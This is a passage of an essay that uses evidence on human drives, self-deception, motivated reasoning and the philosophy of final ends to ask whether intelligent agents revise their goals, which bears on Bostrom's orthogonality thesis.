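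The neuroscience writer Steven Byrnes thinks that evolution supplied something simpler. In *Social status part 2/2*, he proposes one innate drive to feel liked or admired and another to feel feared, each much stronger in some people than in others. Replying to Tyre, he described an "Approval Reward" that occurs when another person, especially a friend or an idol, feels good or bad while thinking about or dealing with oneself. A child first experiences it face to face, and the brain then generalises, so that praise on a forum also feels good. Byrnes thinks this works for some social matters because the idea of being happy overlaps with the idea of another person being happy, and that genetic fitness has no such overlap. He says that the details are speculative. In the discussion under *Social drives 2*, he says that the groups of brain cells he suspects of sorting friends from enemies have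 not been found, as far as he knows.

Other readers doubted that status is a well-defined target. One suggested that people first had certain urges and then gave the name "status" to whatever those urges made them seek. This reader had learned that grooming marks rank in some primates and had felt no new wish to be groomed. Another distinguished four things that Tyre had conflated: acting on a model of the world, planning far ahead, having a single coherent purpose, and aiming at a target that can be defined without looking at what people aim for. This reader thought that status-seekers often do the first two, but that most have a jumble of loosely related wishes and no single purpose.

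Byrnes mentions a possible future in which people become addicted to artificial friends that flatter them. This could serve as a test of what the drive is for. If people were content with the flattery and let their standing among other people decline, the drive was for a feeling. If they found the flattery empty once they remembered that nobody real admired them, Tyre's account would look more plausible.

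What evolved drives make people want affects whether a change of life counts as a change of goals. A banker who becomes a monk has revised his final goal if that goal was high standing as a banker. But if his goal was to feel admired, he may only have moved to a community that admires different things. The change would look the same to his old colleagues in both cases.

### Celibacy, hunger strikes and childlessness

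Lifelong celibacy is the most common way people act against the sex drive on principle. The Vatican counted about 407,000 Catholic priests and 589,000 religious sisters and nuns in 2023. Almost all the sisters and the great majority of the priests have promised to remain celibate, though nobody knows how many keep the promise. Many say they decided after years of thought and prayer, and the Church makes candidates wait years before their final vows.

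A celibate life has rewards, however. A priest or nun gains a community and often the respect of the faithful, so the wish to belong and be admired may outweigh the wish for sex. Some people feel little sexual desire, so they have little to overcome. Others did not choose celibacy themselves. In parts of Tibet, for example, families traditionally sent a young son to a monastery. The most convincing case would be someone who feels strong desire, chose celibacy as an adult and remains celibate after losing the esteem it brought, such as a monk whose monastery has closed and whose neighbours think him a fool. Such people exist, but counting vows does not identify them.

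Hunger strikes are rarer and harder to explain as trading one pleasure for another. In 1981 ten Irish republican prisoners in Northern Ireland starved themselves to death over 46 to 73 days, demanding that the British government stop treating them as ordinary criminals. Dozens of prisoners and their supporters starved to death in Turkey in the early 2000s. These strikes lasted too long to be sudden impulses, since a striker can change his mind at every meal. Hunger usually fades after the first few days, so he resists the fear of death and his family's pleas for much longer than he resists appetite.

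Evolved urges may still have influenced the Irish prisoners. They were loyal to a small group that had suffered together, and each expected that group to honour him. They were also demanding recognition, which is close to demanding status. But a dead man cannot feel admired, so if Byrnes is right about the drive, the hunger strikers must have been moved by the thought of being admired, or by something other than admiration. If we say that a stronger urge must have won in every case, no human act could count against the claim, as with Häggström's reply about the paperclip maker.

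A fairer test is whether the striker's conduct depended on reasons, and in the Irish case it did. The prisoners had an aim and chose to strike after weighing the chances of success. They called the strike off in October 1981, once families had begun to authorise medical treatment for men who fell unconscious, which made further deaths unlikely. They therefore chose their means by reflection. It is much less clear that they chose their end that way, because most of them had committed themselves to the republican cause years before. A hunger strike is strong evidence that people can subordinate their most basic drives to a goal, but poor evidence that they revised the goal by reflection.

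Far more people have no children. The United Nations put the world's fertility rate at about 2.2 births per woman in 2024, compared with about five in the 1960s. In a 2023 survey by the Pew Research Center, 47% of Americans under 50 without children said they were unlikely ever to have any, up from 37% in 2018. Of that 47%, 57% said a major reason was that they just didn't want children, and 44% said a major reason was wanting to focus on other things, such as their careers or interests. Some of these expectations will change.

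Childlessness reduces fitness as much as celibacy does, yet of the three choices it may require the least resistance to any drive. Selection could rely on a desire for sex, which led to babies, and on tenderness towards babies once they arrived, so it did not need to give people a strong wish for children in the abstract. People who use contraception and never have a child can satisfy the desire for sex without ever feeling much of the tenderness. Turke and the anthropologist Patricia Draper have suggested that inherited urges themselves lower the birth rate, an idea Tooby and Cosmides consider promising. On this account, an ancestral woman could judge her resources by how many relatives were there to help her. A prosperous woman in a modern city may have few relatives nearby, feel poor by that measure and have fewer children than she could easily support.

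Some childless people judge a strong desire and refuse to act on it. A woman may long for a baby but decide against having one because she fears passing on a serious illness or thinks it wrong to add to the world's population. The figure for people who just do not want children doesn't cover people like her, and surveys rarely measure how strong the longing was.

### Learning what the drives were for

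Most educated people now know roughly why evolution made sex pleasant and sugar taste good, but very few respond by trying to have as many descendants as possible. *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that one would gladly give up one's own atoms for few purposes, and certainly not for genetic fitness. The essay grants that many people care a great deal about having children. But caring about children differs from caring about fitness, and the difference grows as a person gets better at pursuing either. A man who cared only about fitness would offer his sperm to every clinic that would take it and would see no point in adopting a stranger's child.

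Tooby and Cosmides describe selection as a process in which some designs leave more copies than others, and warn that its "goal" is a figure of speech that people easily take literally. If so, people who use contraception have not disobeyed anyone, and learning where their urges came from does not by itself give them a reason to want something else. This counts against a popular argument, set out in Dynomight's *Indirect lessons from human alignment*, that evolution failed because it was trying to make people maximise reproduction, but people do what feels good instead and birth rates are dropping.

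This gives some support to defenders of the orthogonality thesis. It is what we would expect from the goal preservation argument, since people judge the idea of maximising fitness by what they already care about and find that they would have to give up most of it. Müller and Cannon can explain it equally well: people consider fitness as a goal and rightly conclude that it is not worth having. The two accounts differ over how drives change. A man who learns that sexual jealousy may have evolved to protect men's certainty about their children might begin to distrust his own jealousy, and in time feel less of it. Müller and Cannon would call that goal reflection. Häggström would ask what the man already valued, perhaps his wife's freedom or a quiet life, that made him glad of a reason to distrust it.

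## Does reasoning examine people's drives or serve them?

A man who starts to distrust his jealousy has to judge it with the same mind that feels it. He might examine it fairly, or he might reason his way to the conclusion that his wife's behaviour justifies it. Psychologists call it motivated reasoning when people steer their thinking towards a conclusion they want to reach. If most reflection on drives were like this, people would think about their goals, as Müller and Cannon describe, but would mostly end up with better excuses for them. Two theories about the evolution of human reasoning give some grounds for expecting this.

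### Deceiving oneself to persuade others

The evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers proposed that people deceive themselves because it helps them to deceive others. A liar has to keep track of both the truth and his story, and he may give himself away by fidgeting or hesitating. If people find him out, they are likely to punish him more harshly than someone who was honestly mistaken. Someone who believes his own story avoids these problems. Von Hippel and Trivers (2011), in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, add that people who overrate themselves show more confidence than they have earned, which brings them many social advantages.

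Suppose a woman wants a promotion because she wants status. On Trivers's account, she may come to sincerely believe that the department needs her. If she then asks herself whether her ambition is worth having, she will rely on beliefs that the ambition helped form, without feeling that she is making excuses.

Social scientists have usually explained overconfidence by the comfort it brings, such as a pleasant self-image and less anxiety about the future. Trivers's theory also predicts that people become more overconfident when they have somebody to persuade, and that the extra confidence helps persuade the audience.

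Two economists tested both predictions in a Munich laboratory. They gave 288 people ten minutes to solve up to 15 abstract puzzles and ranked them in anonymous groups of four. Afterwards, they told half the participants that they could earn €15 later by convincing other participants, face to face, that they had done well. The other half knew nothing about these meetings. Everyone then privately estimated the chance that they were among the best two in their group, under a payment rule that rewarded honest estimates. Half the participants were in the top two, so accurate estimates would average 50%. The average was 57.8% among people who didn't know about the meetings and 62.0% among those who expected to persuade someone.

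The 4.2-point gap is small, and leaving out one very pessimistic person in the comparison group makes it statistically insignificant. A follow-up with 400 people found a somewhat larger gap, 60.8% against 54.4%, so the effect is probably real. But most of the overconfidence in the main experiment was present even without an audience.

To test whether confidence persuades, the economists varied it at random by showing each would-be persuader a coloured ball. The computer drew the ball from 15 black and 5 red for people in the top two, and from 5 black and 15 red for everyone else. A black ball therefore suggested a place in the top two, but about a quarter of people could expect a misleading colour. Each person then sat opposite an "employer" and stated in one sentence the probability that they had been in the top two. The employers earned money for judging accurately, yet confidence that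 came from a lucky ball still swayed them. Each additional percentage point of private confidence raised the employer's estimate by about 0.32 points. Roughly half of this effect came through the number the person stated, and the rest presumably through face and manner.

Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) also found that people overrate their performance when they expect to have to persuade others. When participants could seek feedback on how they had done, they searched in a way that brought more flattering results, and the resulting confidence made them more persuasive.

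In *Self-deception facilitates interpersonal persuasion*, Smith, Trivers and von Hippel (2017) offered online volunteers a bonus for writing persuasively about a man called Mark. Some had to make him seem likeable and others unlikeable, and they could watch short videos of him for as long as they wished. In the videos, Mark's behaviour either started good and got steadily worse, or started bad and got steadily better. Volunteers who had to make him seem likeable stopped watching sooner if they saw his good behaviour first. They ended up with a higher opinion of him, and other participants found their essays more convincing.

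Scientific American's *Living a Lie* reports two criticisms of this account by the psychologist Hugo Mercier. He thinks that overconfidence may backfire in the long run, which a meeting of a few seconds between strangers cannot test. He also thinks that "self-deception" is a misleading name, because no part of the mind is deliberately fooling another part. The experiment with Mark supports this second criticism, because participants could stop looking once they liked what they had seen, so nobody had to know the truth and hide it from themselves.

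These experiments measured beliefs about test scores and about a stranger, not what people want, so the link to drives comes from other work. Before Cameron Anderson argued that people want status for its own sake, he and other colleagues found that people prompted to desire status rated themselves more highly on skills useful for gaining it in business. This suggests that the desire for status can bias some of the beliefs a person would use to judge that desire.

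### Reasoning as a tool for argument

Mercier and Sperber propose in *Why do humans reason?* (2011) that the function of reasoning in general is to produce arguments and to evaluate those of others. They find it strange that reasoning so often leaves people more firmly attached to their mistakes, if it evolved to help individuals find the truth and make good decisions.

According to the theory, people gain a great deal from what others tell them, but it makes sense not to believe everything, because others may be wrong or dishonest. A speaker can try to persuade a wary listener by offering reasons, which the listener can check without trusting the speaker. Speakers therefore benefit from being good at finding support for what they already think, and listeners benefit from being able to tell whether that support is good.

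The theory therefore predicts that people who reason alone will mostly collect arguments for their own side. This confirmation bias, which psychologists usually treat as a defect, is what one would expect in someone preparing to argue. The theory also predicts that people will favour choices that are easy to justify, even if those choices are no better. A graduate might take a job in a bank because she can explain it to her parents, and her reasons for taking it would be sincere. But people should be much more demanding of other people's arguments, and they should reason better in groups whose members disagree.

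One critic of Mercier and Sperber accepted that reasoning may have evolved mainly for argument, but held that people had since put it to another use, in reflection and in important decisions. Feathers, similarly, probably kept birds' ancestors warm before any of them flew. If this critic is right, the origin of reasoning does not determine how well people can use it to examine their drives. Another critic complained that the field has not clearly defined the skills of understanding, producing and evaluating arguments. Some experiments test whether people notice a flaw in an argument's structure, and others test how they respond to its content, so a person might do well in one kind and badly in the other.

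### Are clever people more partisan?

Both theories leave open whether intelligence reduces the bias or increases it. A more intelligent person might notice her bias more easily, but she might also be better at defending what she already wants to think. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, reported evidence for the second possibility.

"Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government" argues that an ordinary citizen's opinion about gun control has almost no effect on crime, but that a citizen whose opinion the group rejects can lose friends, trust and even work. People who want to keep their place in a group therefore have a reason to read the evidence as the group does, and those who are good with figures are better able to do so.

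To test this, Kahan and colleagues gave 1,111 American adults a problem that tempts people into a quick wrong answer. Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data*, reproduce the figures. In one version they described a trial of a skin cream:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

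People who used the cream were less likely to recover. Of the 298 who used it, 223 got better, or about 75%, compared with 107 of the 128 who did not use it, or about 84%. The cream can look effective because 223 is much larger than 75, the number of users who did not get better, and also larger than 107, but the groups differ in size, so the proportions have to be compared. In another version, the researchers swapped the column headings, which reversed the right answer. In two more, they kept the numbers but presented them as data on whether crime rose or fell in cities that had banned people from carrying concealed handguns.

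Of all participants, 59% gave the wrong answer. Among the top tenth on a numeracy test, 75% solved the skin cream problem, but only 57% solved the gun control problem. Kahan and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate how much people's politics affected their answers about guns. Highly numerate partisans were 45 percentage points more likely to reach the right answer when it suited their side than when it did not. Among partisans with low numeracy, the gap was 25 points. These gaps differ by 20 points, with a wide margin of error of 16 points either way. Politics made no meaningful difference to answers about the cream.

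A simplified equation shows what later researchers were trying to reproduce:

$$P(\text{correct}) = a + bN + cS + dNS$$

Here $N$ is a person's numeracy, and $S$ is 1 if the right answer suits the person's side and 0 otherwise. $b$ measures how much numeracy helps with an unwelcome answer, $c$ measures the advantage of a welcome one, and $d$ measures how much numeracy increases that advantage. Kahan and colleagues found $b$ close to zero and $d$ clearly positive, as if numerate people used their skill only when it helped their side.

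Several teams soon failed to find this effect. A guest post for Kahan's Cultural Cognition Project (2017) disputed an early failure because the researchers had been testing a way to reduce bias. Kahan and his colleagues also argued that small samples of whoever was available could not settle the question. To meet this objection, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand recruited 2,355 Americans for *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (2023). They used a nationally representative panel that one of the original researchers had already agreed was representative enough. They kept the original numbers and used five political topics, including gun control.

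People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their side, so $c$ was positive. Numeracy helped about as much with unwelcome answers as with welcome ones ($b$ = 0.110, $d$ = 0.002). On gun control alone, the less numerate half did 19 points better when the answer was welcome and the more numerate half did 2 points better, but the difference between the halves was not statistically significant.

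Stagnaro and colleagues count six failed replications, three mixed results and one success, which an independent team obtained with Australian participants. They class Persson and colleagues' *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021) as mixed, while the philosophical paper *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* lists it as a failure.

Kahan's result might also be explained by people's prior beliefs rather than their group loyalty. Someone who has read ten reports that handgun bans reduce crime has a reason to doubt an eleventh that finds the opposite, whatever her friends think. Since Democrats and Republicans begin with different beliefs about guns, they would read the same table differently even if neither cared about belonging to a group. When Yu and Opfer repeated the experiment with 1,000 American adults, they found no such effect of numeracy when they grouped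 people by politics, but they did when they grouped people by their earlier opinion on gun control. However, Stagnaro and colleagues found that taking earlier opinions into account reduced the advantage of a welcome answer only from 9.3 to 8.1 points, so prior beliefs seem to explain only a little of the bias.

More recent evidence supports the same conclusion. In *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025) asked British participants to judge from figures whether allowing more Muslim prayer rooms in German towns had increased or reduced support for Islamic extremism. In the first experiment, 70.5% of the least authoritarian participants answered correctly when the figures showed a reduction, but only 52.3% did when they showed an increase. Numeracy did not enlarge this bias, but even the most numerate participants did worse on this topic, getting 88.5%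 of the skin cream problems right and only 68.3% of those about prayer rooms.

In a 2013 review, the psychologists Keith Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak concluded that intelligence has very little to do with the size of what they call myside bias, the tendency to favour one's own opinions when looking for evidence and judging it. Most later evidence supports their conclusion, which also fits the existence of educated extremists better than the idea that intelligence makes people fair does.

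This evidence does not fully support Müller and Cannon, who expect the ability to reflect on goals to grow with general intelligence. Fairness to the other side apparently does not grow with it, at least among people. Intelligence does help people reach conclusions they dislike, because numerate people did better even when the answer was unwelcome. A highly intelligent person may therefore understand the case against her ambition better than most people would, but still be just as biased toward the case for it.

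### Does bias make reflection powerless?

Evidence that reasoning is biased does not establish the much stronger claim that it only leads people where their drives and loyalties would have taken them anyway. Bathroom scales that read two kilos too high still show when someone has lost weight. Stagnaro and colleagues found a 9-point advantage for welcome answers, but many people still reached unwelcome ones.

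Gustafsson and colleagues tried to weaken the bias by first giving people a written explanation of how to work out the answer. This raised accuracy from 53.4% to 63.3% but reduced the bias only slightly, and they suspect that many people skipped the explanation. In a second experiment they put the percentages in the table, and the bias shrank substantially. Yu and Opfer instead drew each group as a line, shaded to show what proportion of cities had more crime and what proportion had less. Accuracy was 75% higher with the lines than with the table, even for people whose politics the data contradicted. Much of the bias in these experiments therefore came from people falling back on their opinions when a problem was hard, since many accepted an answer they disliked when they could easily see that it was right.

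Mercier and Sperber's theory gives a further reason to separate the two claims, since it requires people to be better at judging arguments than at making them. One source of evidence is a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People must choose which cards to turn over to check the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Most choose E and 4, or E alone. The right choice is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, while nothing behind the 4 could. Only about one person in ten gets this right alone, but in an experiment that Mercier and Sperber cite, about three-quarters of small groups did so after discussing it. A group may need only one member who sees the answer, but the others still have to recognise that this member's argument is better than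 their own.

Emmanuel Trouche, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and Mercier later tested the difference between producing and judging arguments more directly. They asked people to solve reasoning problems and give arguments for their answers, then to evaluate other people's arguments about the same problems. One of these was actually the person's own argument, presented as somebody else's. In two experiments, 56% and 58% of the people who did not notice the trick rejected their own argument. They were more likely to reject it if it had supported a wrong answer, so they could recognize bad reasoning and were not just hostile to other people's views. They had not been critical enough of the same reasoning when they knew it was theirs.

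Self-deception is unlikely to have evolved in a species whose members did not respond to reasons. Believing one's own story makes it more convincing only if beliefs influence behavior, and speakers could have gained from being able to produce arguments only if listeners sometimes changed their minds in response. Both theories therefore describe reasoning that can influence people, although often in a direction that suits someone's interests.

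But none of these experiments asked people to judge a drive. Wason's puzzle and the skin cream problem have answers that anyone can check once they have heard the explanation. The question of whether status is worth twenty years of a woman's life has no such answer, and she could reject every argument against her ambition without making a mistake that others could point to. If her friends share the ambition, talking with them will only give her more reasons for it. Whether conversation changes people's views probably depends a good deal on whom they talk to.

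The evidence on groups also applies to Müller and Cannon's example of the person raised to count sand. If she reasons alone, which is when Mercier and Sperber expect reasoning to work worst, she will probably find good reasons to go on counting. She would be more likely to reconsider if she had to defend the counting to someone who saw no point in it.

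## When people revise their values, do their final ends change?

Suppose a woman raised to count sand meets someone who sees no point in it, gives up counting and becomes a nurse. Müller and Cannon would say that she has revised her goal. A sceptic would say that she has only found a better way to be useful or loved. If people only ever change their means and never their final ends, these changes are no evidence against Bostrom's orthogonality thesis.

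### The argument that people revise only means

The sceptic's case goes back to the eighteenth century, when David Hume argued in *Of the influencing motives of the will* that reasoning tells people what is true and what causes what, but that none of this moves anyone who does not already care about the result. A merchant, for example, adds up an account because he wants to pay what he owes. On this view, a passion is unreasonable only if it rests on a false belief or leads someone to choose means that will not work, and in both cases the mistake lies in a belief. A man who longs for a fruit because he expects it to be delicious stops longing for it once he learns that it is not. Where there is no such mistake, Hume saw nothing unreasonable in preferring "the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger".

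People often feel that they have reasoned themselves out of a desire. Hume's explanation was that some passions, such as kindness to children and the love of life, are so calm that people mistake them for reason. If a woman thinks quietly for an evening and then turns down a promotion to see more of her children, Hume would say that her love for her children, a calm passion, overcame her ambition, a violent one, though she may feel that reason did.

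In a later work, *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, Hume imagined asking a man why he exercises. The man says he wants to stay healthy because sickness is painful, but he cannot say why he hates pain. He might instead say that he needs health for his work, work for money, and money for pleasure, but he cannot say why he wants pleasure. Hume concluded that reasons cannot go back forever, so people must want something for its own sake.

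Applied to a change of values, this becomes a regress argument:

1. To judge whether an end is worth having, a person needs a standard.
2. The standard can move her only if she cares about what it measures, so it is itself one of her ends.
3. If she gives up one end because it does badly by the standard of another, the other end was the more basic of the two.
4. She can judge that end as well, but only by a further one, and she has to stop somewhere.
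5. The end at which she stops is her final end, and she has not revised it.

Häggström's answer to Lindenfors applied much the same reasoning to a machine. Müller and Cannon acknowledged the problem in the LessWrong discussion, where they wondered whether anyone can judge anything without some fixed goal.

The neuroscience writer Steven Byrnes offered a psychological version of Hume's view. He thinks that people who reason about ethics are weighing some of their desires against others, and that these desires ultimately come from innate instincts, many of them social. The instincts are not consistent, so a person may want to do something when she thinks about it one way and want to avoid it when she thinks about it another way. She then has to hold both desires in mind and decide. Byrnes doubts that reasoning can create a new desire from nothing. If someone said it was ethical to buy bananas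 and paint them purple because too many bananas are yellow, a listener could keep asking why, and the explanation would have to end at something the listener already found desirable or undesirable.

Other commenters drew the sceptic's conclusion. One argued that most of what people call goals are means, and that people have trouble seeing their final goals. On this view, someone who stops wanting chocolate after reading how much fat it contains has learned that she cares more about being thin. The commenter who described the child raised to make paperclips suggested that the child might really have wanted safety, or the pleasure of seeing its mother smile.

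These examples are plausible, but they do not show that a person's final ends stay fixed. On Byrnes's account, two people with the same instincts might think about their lives differently and come to pursue different things, each for its own sake. An observer would then learn little about either person's final ends from the instincts they share.

The regress argument also concerns how people can justify a change of ends, but ends may change without justification. Hume himself wrote that once someone knows all the facts of a case, the mind "feels some new impression of affection or disgust". Strohmaier and Messerli's *Preference Change* (2023) describes an outgoing person who stops enjoying company after a letter brings news of a loved one's death. The news caused the change, but nothing the person already wanted made it reasonable. Such a change gives little support to Müller and Cannon's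 argument, because it involves no reflection.

The philosopher Bernard Williams gave reflection a larger role. *Internal and external reasons* (1979) begins with the model that a person has a reason to do something only if it serves one of her desires. Williams calls this model "sub-Humean", since Hume's own views were more complex, and says it is too simple. He agrees that a person's reasons depend on what she already cares about, but he counts her loyalties, projects, emotional habits and ways of evaluating things as well as her desires. Deliberation also does more than find the means to an end. A passage quoted by Hills, in *Why Prefer a System of Desires?*, mentions deciding in what order to satisfy one's wants, which of two conflicting wants matters more, and what would make for an entertaining evening. Williams thought deliberation could also add and remove desires, as when someone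 imagines a longed-for life in detail and stops wanting it. So the sand counter could reason her way to nursing, but only from something she already cared about.

### Deciding what a vague end amounts to

Aristotle wrote that people deliberate about means, not ends. In the early 1960s the philosopher Aurel Kolnai replied with an essay called "Deliberation Is of Ends". One defence of Kolnai's title is that many ends are vague, so a person has to work out what they amount to before looking for means. Wiggins (1980), in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, finds this idea in Aristotle himself, and argues that choice often concerns different specifications of a person's end. Someone who wants an entertaining evening and chooses a good dinner with friends is settling what "entertaining" will mean that night. The evening consists of the dinner, whereas a bus ride to a theatre only causes someone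 to arrive there.

The same can happen with ends that shape a whole life. A man may want to be a good father and take this to mean earning enough for his family. After his son falls ill, he may decide it means being at home, and give up income he would once have refused to lose. He would still describe his end in the same words, but he now wants something different.

The father could also have decided that being a good father meant earning even more, which raises the worry that people specify their ends arbitrarily. The philosopher Henry Richardson answers in his thesis, *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, that people should choose the specification that fits best with all their other ends, and that trained perception helps them notice which ends are at stake in a situation. He argues that people can settle even their ultimate ends this way, and Richardson (1994) develops the theory at book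 length. On this view, the father can ask which idea of fatherhood fits with his marriage, his health and what he now knows about his son, without deriving it from a higher end.

The sceptic will say that the father always wanted whatever was best for the boy and has only discovered what that is. This is probably right if his original wish and the facts together allowed only one answer. But two fathers who start with the same vague wish and learn the same facts might settle on different answers without either making a mistake. If so, specifying the end has added something to it. In such a case, though, temperament may have contributed more to the answer than reasoning did, which is a difficulty for Richardson.

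### Choosing something to care about

The philosopher David Schmidtz (2008), in *Choosing Ends*, accepts part of the regress argument. He agrees that a person can justify an instrumental end by showing that it leads to a further end, but cannot justify a final end this way. He thinks people can still choose final ends rationally, because some ends consist in acquiring other ends. He calls these maieutic ends, from the Greek word for midwifery.

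A student might want a career to devote herself to. Treating medicine as a means won't give her that, since a doctor who cared about her patients only because caring gave her life a purpose would not really be devoted to them. If she chooses medicine and the choice works out, she will come to want her patients to recover for their own sake. She adopted this end because she needed something to care about, but that isn't why she treats a patient. She now has a final end she did not have before, because she would still want her patients to get well if she stopped worrying about whether her life had a purpose. This is true even if, as a sceptic could say, her final end was always to have a purpose in life.

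Schmidtz's student is looking for something to care about, and several careers might meet that need. In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard considers people who want to acquire a particular value that they cannot yet fully appreciate. For example, a student in a music appreciation class may find symphonies dull. If she could already see why they were worth hearing, she would have less need of the class. Callard says that she acts on a "proleptic" reason. Part of this reason is something she can grasp now, such as her admiration for a teacher, and part is a stand-in for a reason she expects to understand later.

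A sceptic would suspect that the student is using music to seem cultured and gain status, which is surely true of some people. One way to find out is to ask how she would feel if everyone thought she was a music lover but symphonies still bored her. If she would be satisfied, she wanted the reputation, but if she would feel that she had failed, she wanted to love music, even though she did not love it at the start. Callard's account does not guarantee that the new value will be good. A young man could work his way into the beliefs of a violent sect in the same way, expecting to understand them later.

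### Ends that correct one another

Strohmaier and Messerli argue that some preferences must be basic. If every preference rested on another, the chain would either be endless, which a finite brain could not store, or run in a circle. They find it odd for someone to say that she prefers a career in philosophy to one in finance because she prefers thought to money, and that she prefers thought to money because she prefers philosophy to finance. It is more natural for the explanation to stop at a basic preference, as when someone just likes the smell of old books better than Chanel No. 5.

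Even if some preferences are basic at any given moment, different ones may be basic at different times in a person's life. The regress argument shows at most that whenever someone revises an end, she keeps some other end in place. It does not show that she keeps the same end every time, just as a family can have someone at home with the baby every evening without it always being the same person.

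Suppose a woman cares about her career, her family and honesty. At thirty she decides that her ambition is making her family miserable, and in time she stops caring about getting ahead. At forty her brother asks her to lie for him in court. She refuses, and comes to believe that loyalty to relatives matters much less than she had thought. At fifty she notices that she has often used honesty as an excuse for cruelty, and she stops valuing it for its own sake. Each time she judged one end by others she still held, but over twenty years she revised all three.

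The sceptic might answer that a fixed ranking of all her ends, unknown even to her, determined each decision. But like Häggström's answer to Lindenfors, this explanation would be consistent with anything she did. The example does depend on her having several ends, since a person with only one would have no other end to correct it with.

### When a means becomes an end

In 1937 the psychologist Gordon Allport argued that people often come to want for its own sake something they first wanted as a means to something else. He called this the functional autonomy of motives. A man may go to sea to earn a living and grow to love it. Years later he is a rich banker who no longer needs a sailor's wages, but he still longs for the sea. A miser who hoards worthless banknotes has undergone the same kind of change.

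In *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents* (2018), Herd, Read and colleagues propose that people can acquire new goals through reward learning. When a hungry animal finds food, its brain releases dopamine, which strengthens the actions that led to the food. Things and ideas that reliably predict a reward then become rewarding themselves, and people begin to pursue them directly. Herd and colleagues think people learn to pursue money this way, and they call the resulting change motivation drift. They distinguish it from a change in how someone understands a goal, as when a person who wants to protect pets decides that cows are pets too.

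Herd and colleagues give the example of a Christian who helps the poor in order to obey God and reach heaven, then loses her faith and goes on helping. She may now justify her charity by a new moral philosophy or by ordinary decency. They suggest that the charity had become rewarding through its long association with her religious hopes, and that she found the new justification afterwards. She might also have been moved by compassion from the beginning, and have thought of it as obedience because her church described it that way. Herd and colleagues offer the case as an illustration and did no experiment to decide between these explanations.

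Motivation drift weakens the argument about the child raised to make paperclips. The commenter may be right that the child first made them to see its mother smile. But after thirty years of making them, the adult may still want to when the mother is dead and nobody else cares. The original motive therefore does not settle what the person's final end is now. This drift does not support Müller and Cannon either, because the adult may never have reflected on paperclips. The result would be an intelligent person with a bizarre final end, a combination that Bostrom's thesis allows.

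### Fixed tastes and growing skill

The economists George Stigler and Becker (1977) took the opposite position to Allport's in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*. They proposed that economists should treat tastes as stable over time and similar between people, like the Rocky Mountains, which "will be there next year, too, and are the same to all men". They tried to show that even behaviour that looks like an obvious change of taste can result from changes in prices, incomes, knowledge and skill while tastes stay the same.

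People who listen to a lot of good music often come to want more of it, which the economist Alfred Marshall had described as a change in the listener's tastes. Stigler and Becker write the listener's utility, the quantity that she tries to make as large as possible, as

$$U = U(M, Z), \qquad M = M(t_m, S_m)$$

Here $M$ is the amount of music appreciation she enjoys, and $Z$ is everything else she enjoys. Appreciation depends on $t_m$, the time she spends on music, and on $S_m$, her "music capital", the skill she has built up from earlier listening and education. The function $U$ never changes. As she gains skill, each unit of appreciation takes her less time, so she chooses more of it.

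A small example shows how this works. Suppose Anna has ten hours of free time a week, and her utility is $\sqrt{M} + \sqrt{Z}$. An hour of music gives her $S$ units of appreciation, so $M = St$, where $t$ is the number of hours she listens. An hour of anything else gives her one unit of other enjoyment, so $Z = 10 - t$. She does best when one more hour of music would add exactly as much to her utility as one more hour of something else:

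$$\frac{\sqrt{S}}{2\sqrt{t}} = \frac{1}{2\sqrt{10-t}}, \quad \text{so} \quad t = \frac{10S}{1+S}$$

| Anna's skill ($S$) | Time that one unit of appreciation costs | Hours of music | Hours of other things | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4 hours | 2 | 8 | 3.54 |
| 1 | 1 hour | 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 4 | 15 minutes | 8 | 2 | 7.07 |

Anna has wanted the same things throughout, though her friends would say that she has become a music lover. In the full model, she also takes into account that listening today will make later listening more rewarding.

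Stigler and Becker explain heroin addiction as a constant desire for euphoria, with each dose reducing the user's ability to get euphoria from later doses. A user determined to have nearly as much euphoria as before takes more heroin while enjoying it less. They also treat fashion as a stable wish for social distinction, which people have to satisfy with new clothes as the old ones become common. Young people change their ways more readily than old people, but this need not mean that their values are more flexible. Old people have spent decades acquiring skills that suit the old ways, and they have fewer years left to benefit from learning new ones.

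Stigler and Becker treated tastes as fixed because they thought this was the more useful assumption, and they did not claim to have proved it. They called their thesis "an assertion about the world, not a proposition in logic" and said they would welcome an explanation of why some people become addicted to alcohol and others to Mozart.

### Telling a new end from a new means

Anna's friend Beth never gets better at listening, so an hour of music always gives her one unit of appreciation, but she comes to care more about music. Her utility is $\sqrt{wM} + \sqrt{Z}$, and the weight $w$ rises from 0.25 to 1 and then to 4. Because $M$ equals $t$ for Beth, she maximises $\sqrt{wt} + \sqrt{10-t}$, while Anna maximises $\sqrt{St} + \sqrt{10-t}$. The two formulas are the same except that one uses $w$ and the other uses $S$. Beth will therefore also listen for two hours a week, then five, then eight,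 and she will respond exactly as Anna does if concerts become more expensive or she gains a free evening. Nobody could tell from their listening that Beth's tastes had changed and Anna's had not.

Survey data on music raise the same problem. *Demand* (2011), a chapter on the economics of the arts, reports an Italian survey in which people who took part in musical activities listened to all kinds of music, while others kept mostly to popular music. Musicians may have the skill to enjoy more kinds of music, or making music may have changed their tastes. The chapter also mentions "learning by consuming", the idea that people discover by experience what they like, which would mean the musicians had these tastes from the start.

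Some philosophers have built formal models in which tastes can change. *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change*, by Richard Bradley, compares three models. One explains every change of preference by new information, another also lets a person's prior beliefs change, and the most general one lets her fundamental desires change too. In *A model of non-informational preference change*, Dietrich and List (2011) represent each option as a point in a multidimensional space, where only some dimensions matter to a person at a given time. The dimensions of a job might include salary, commute and prestige. If prestige stops mattering to her, she may rank two jobs differently without learning anything new about either.

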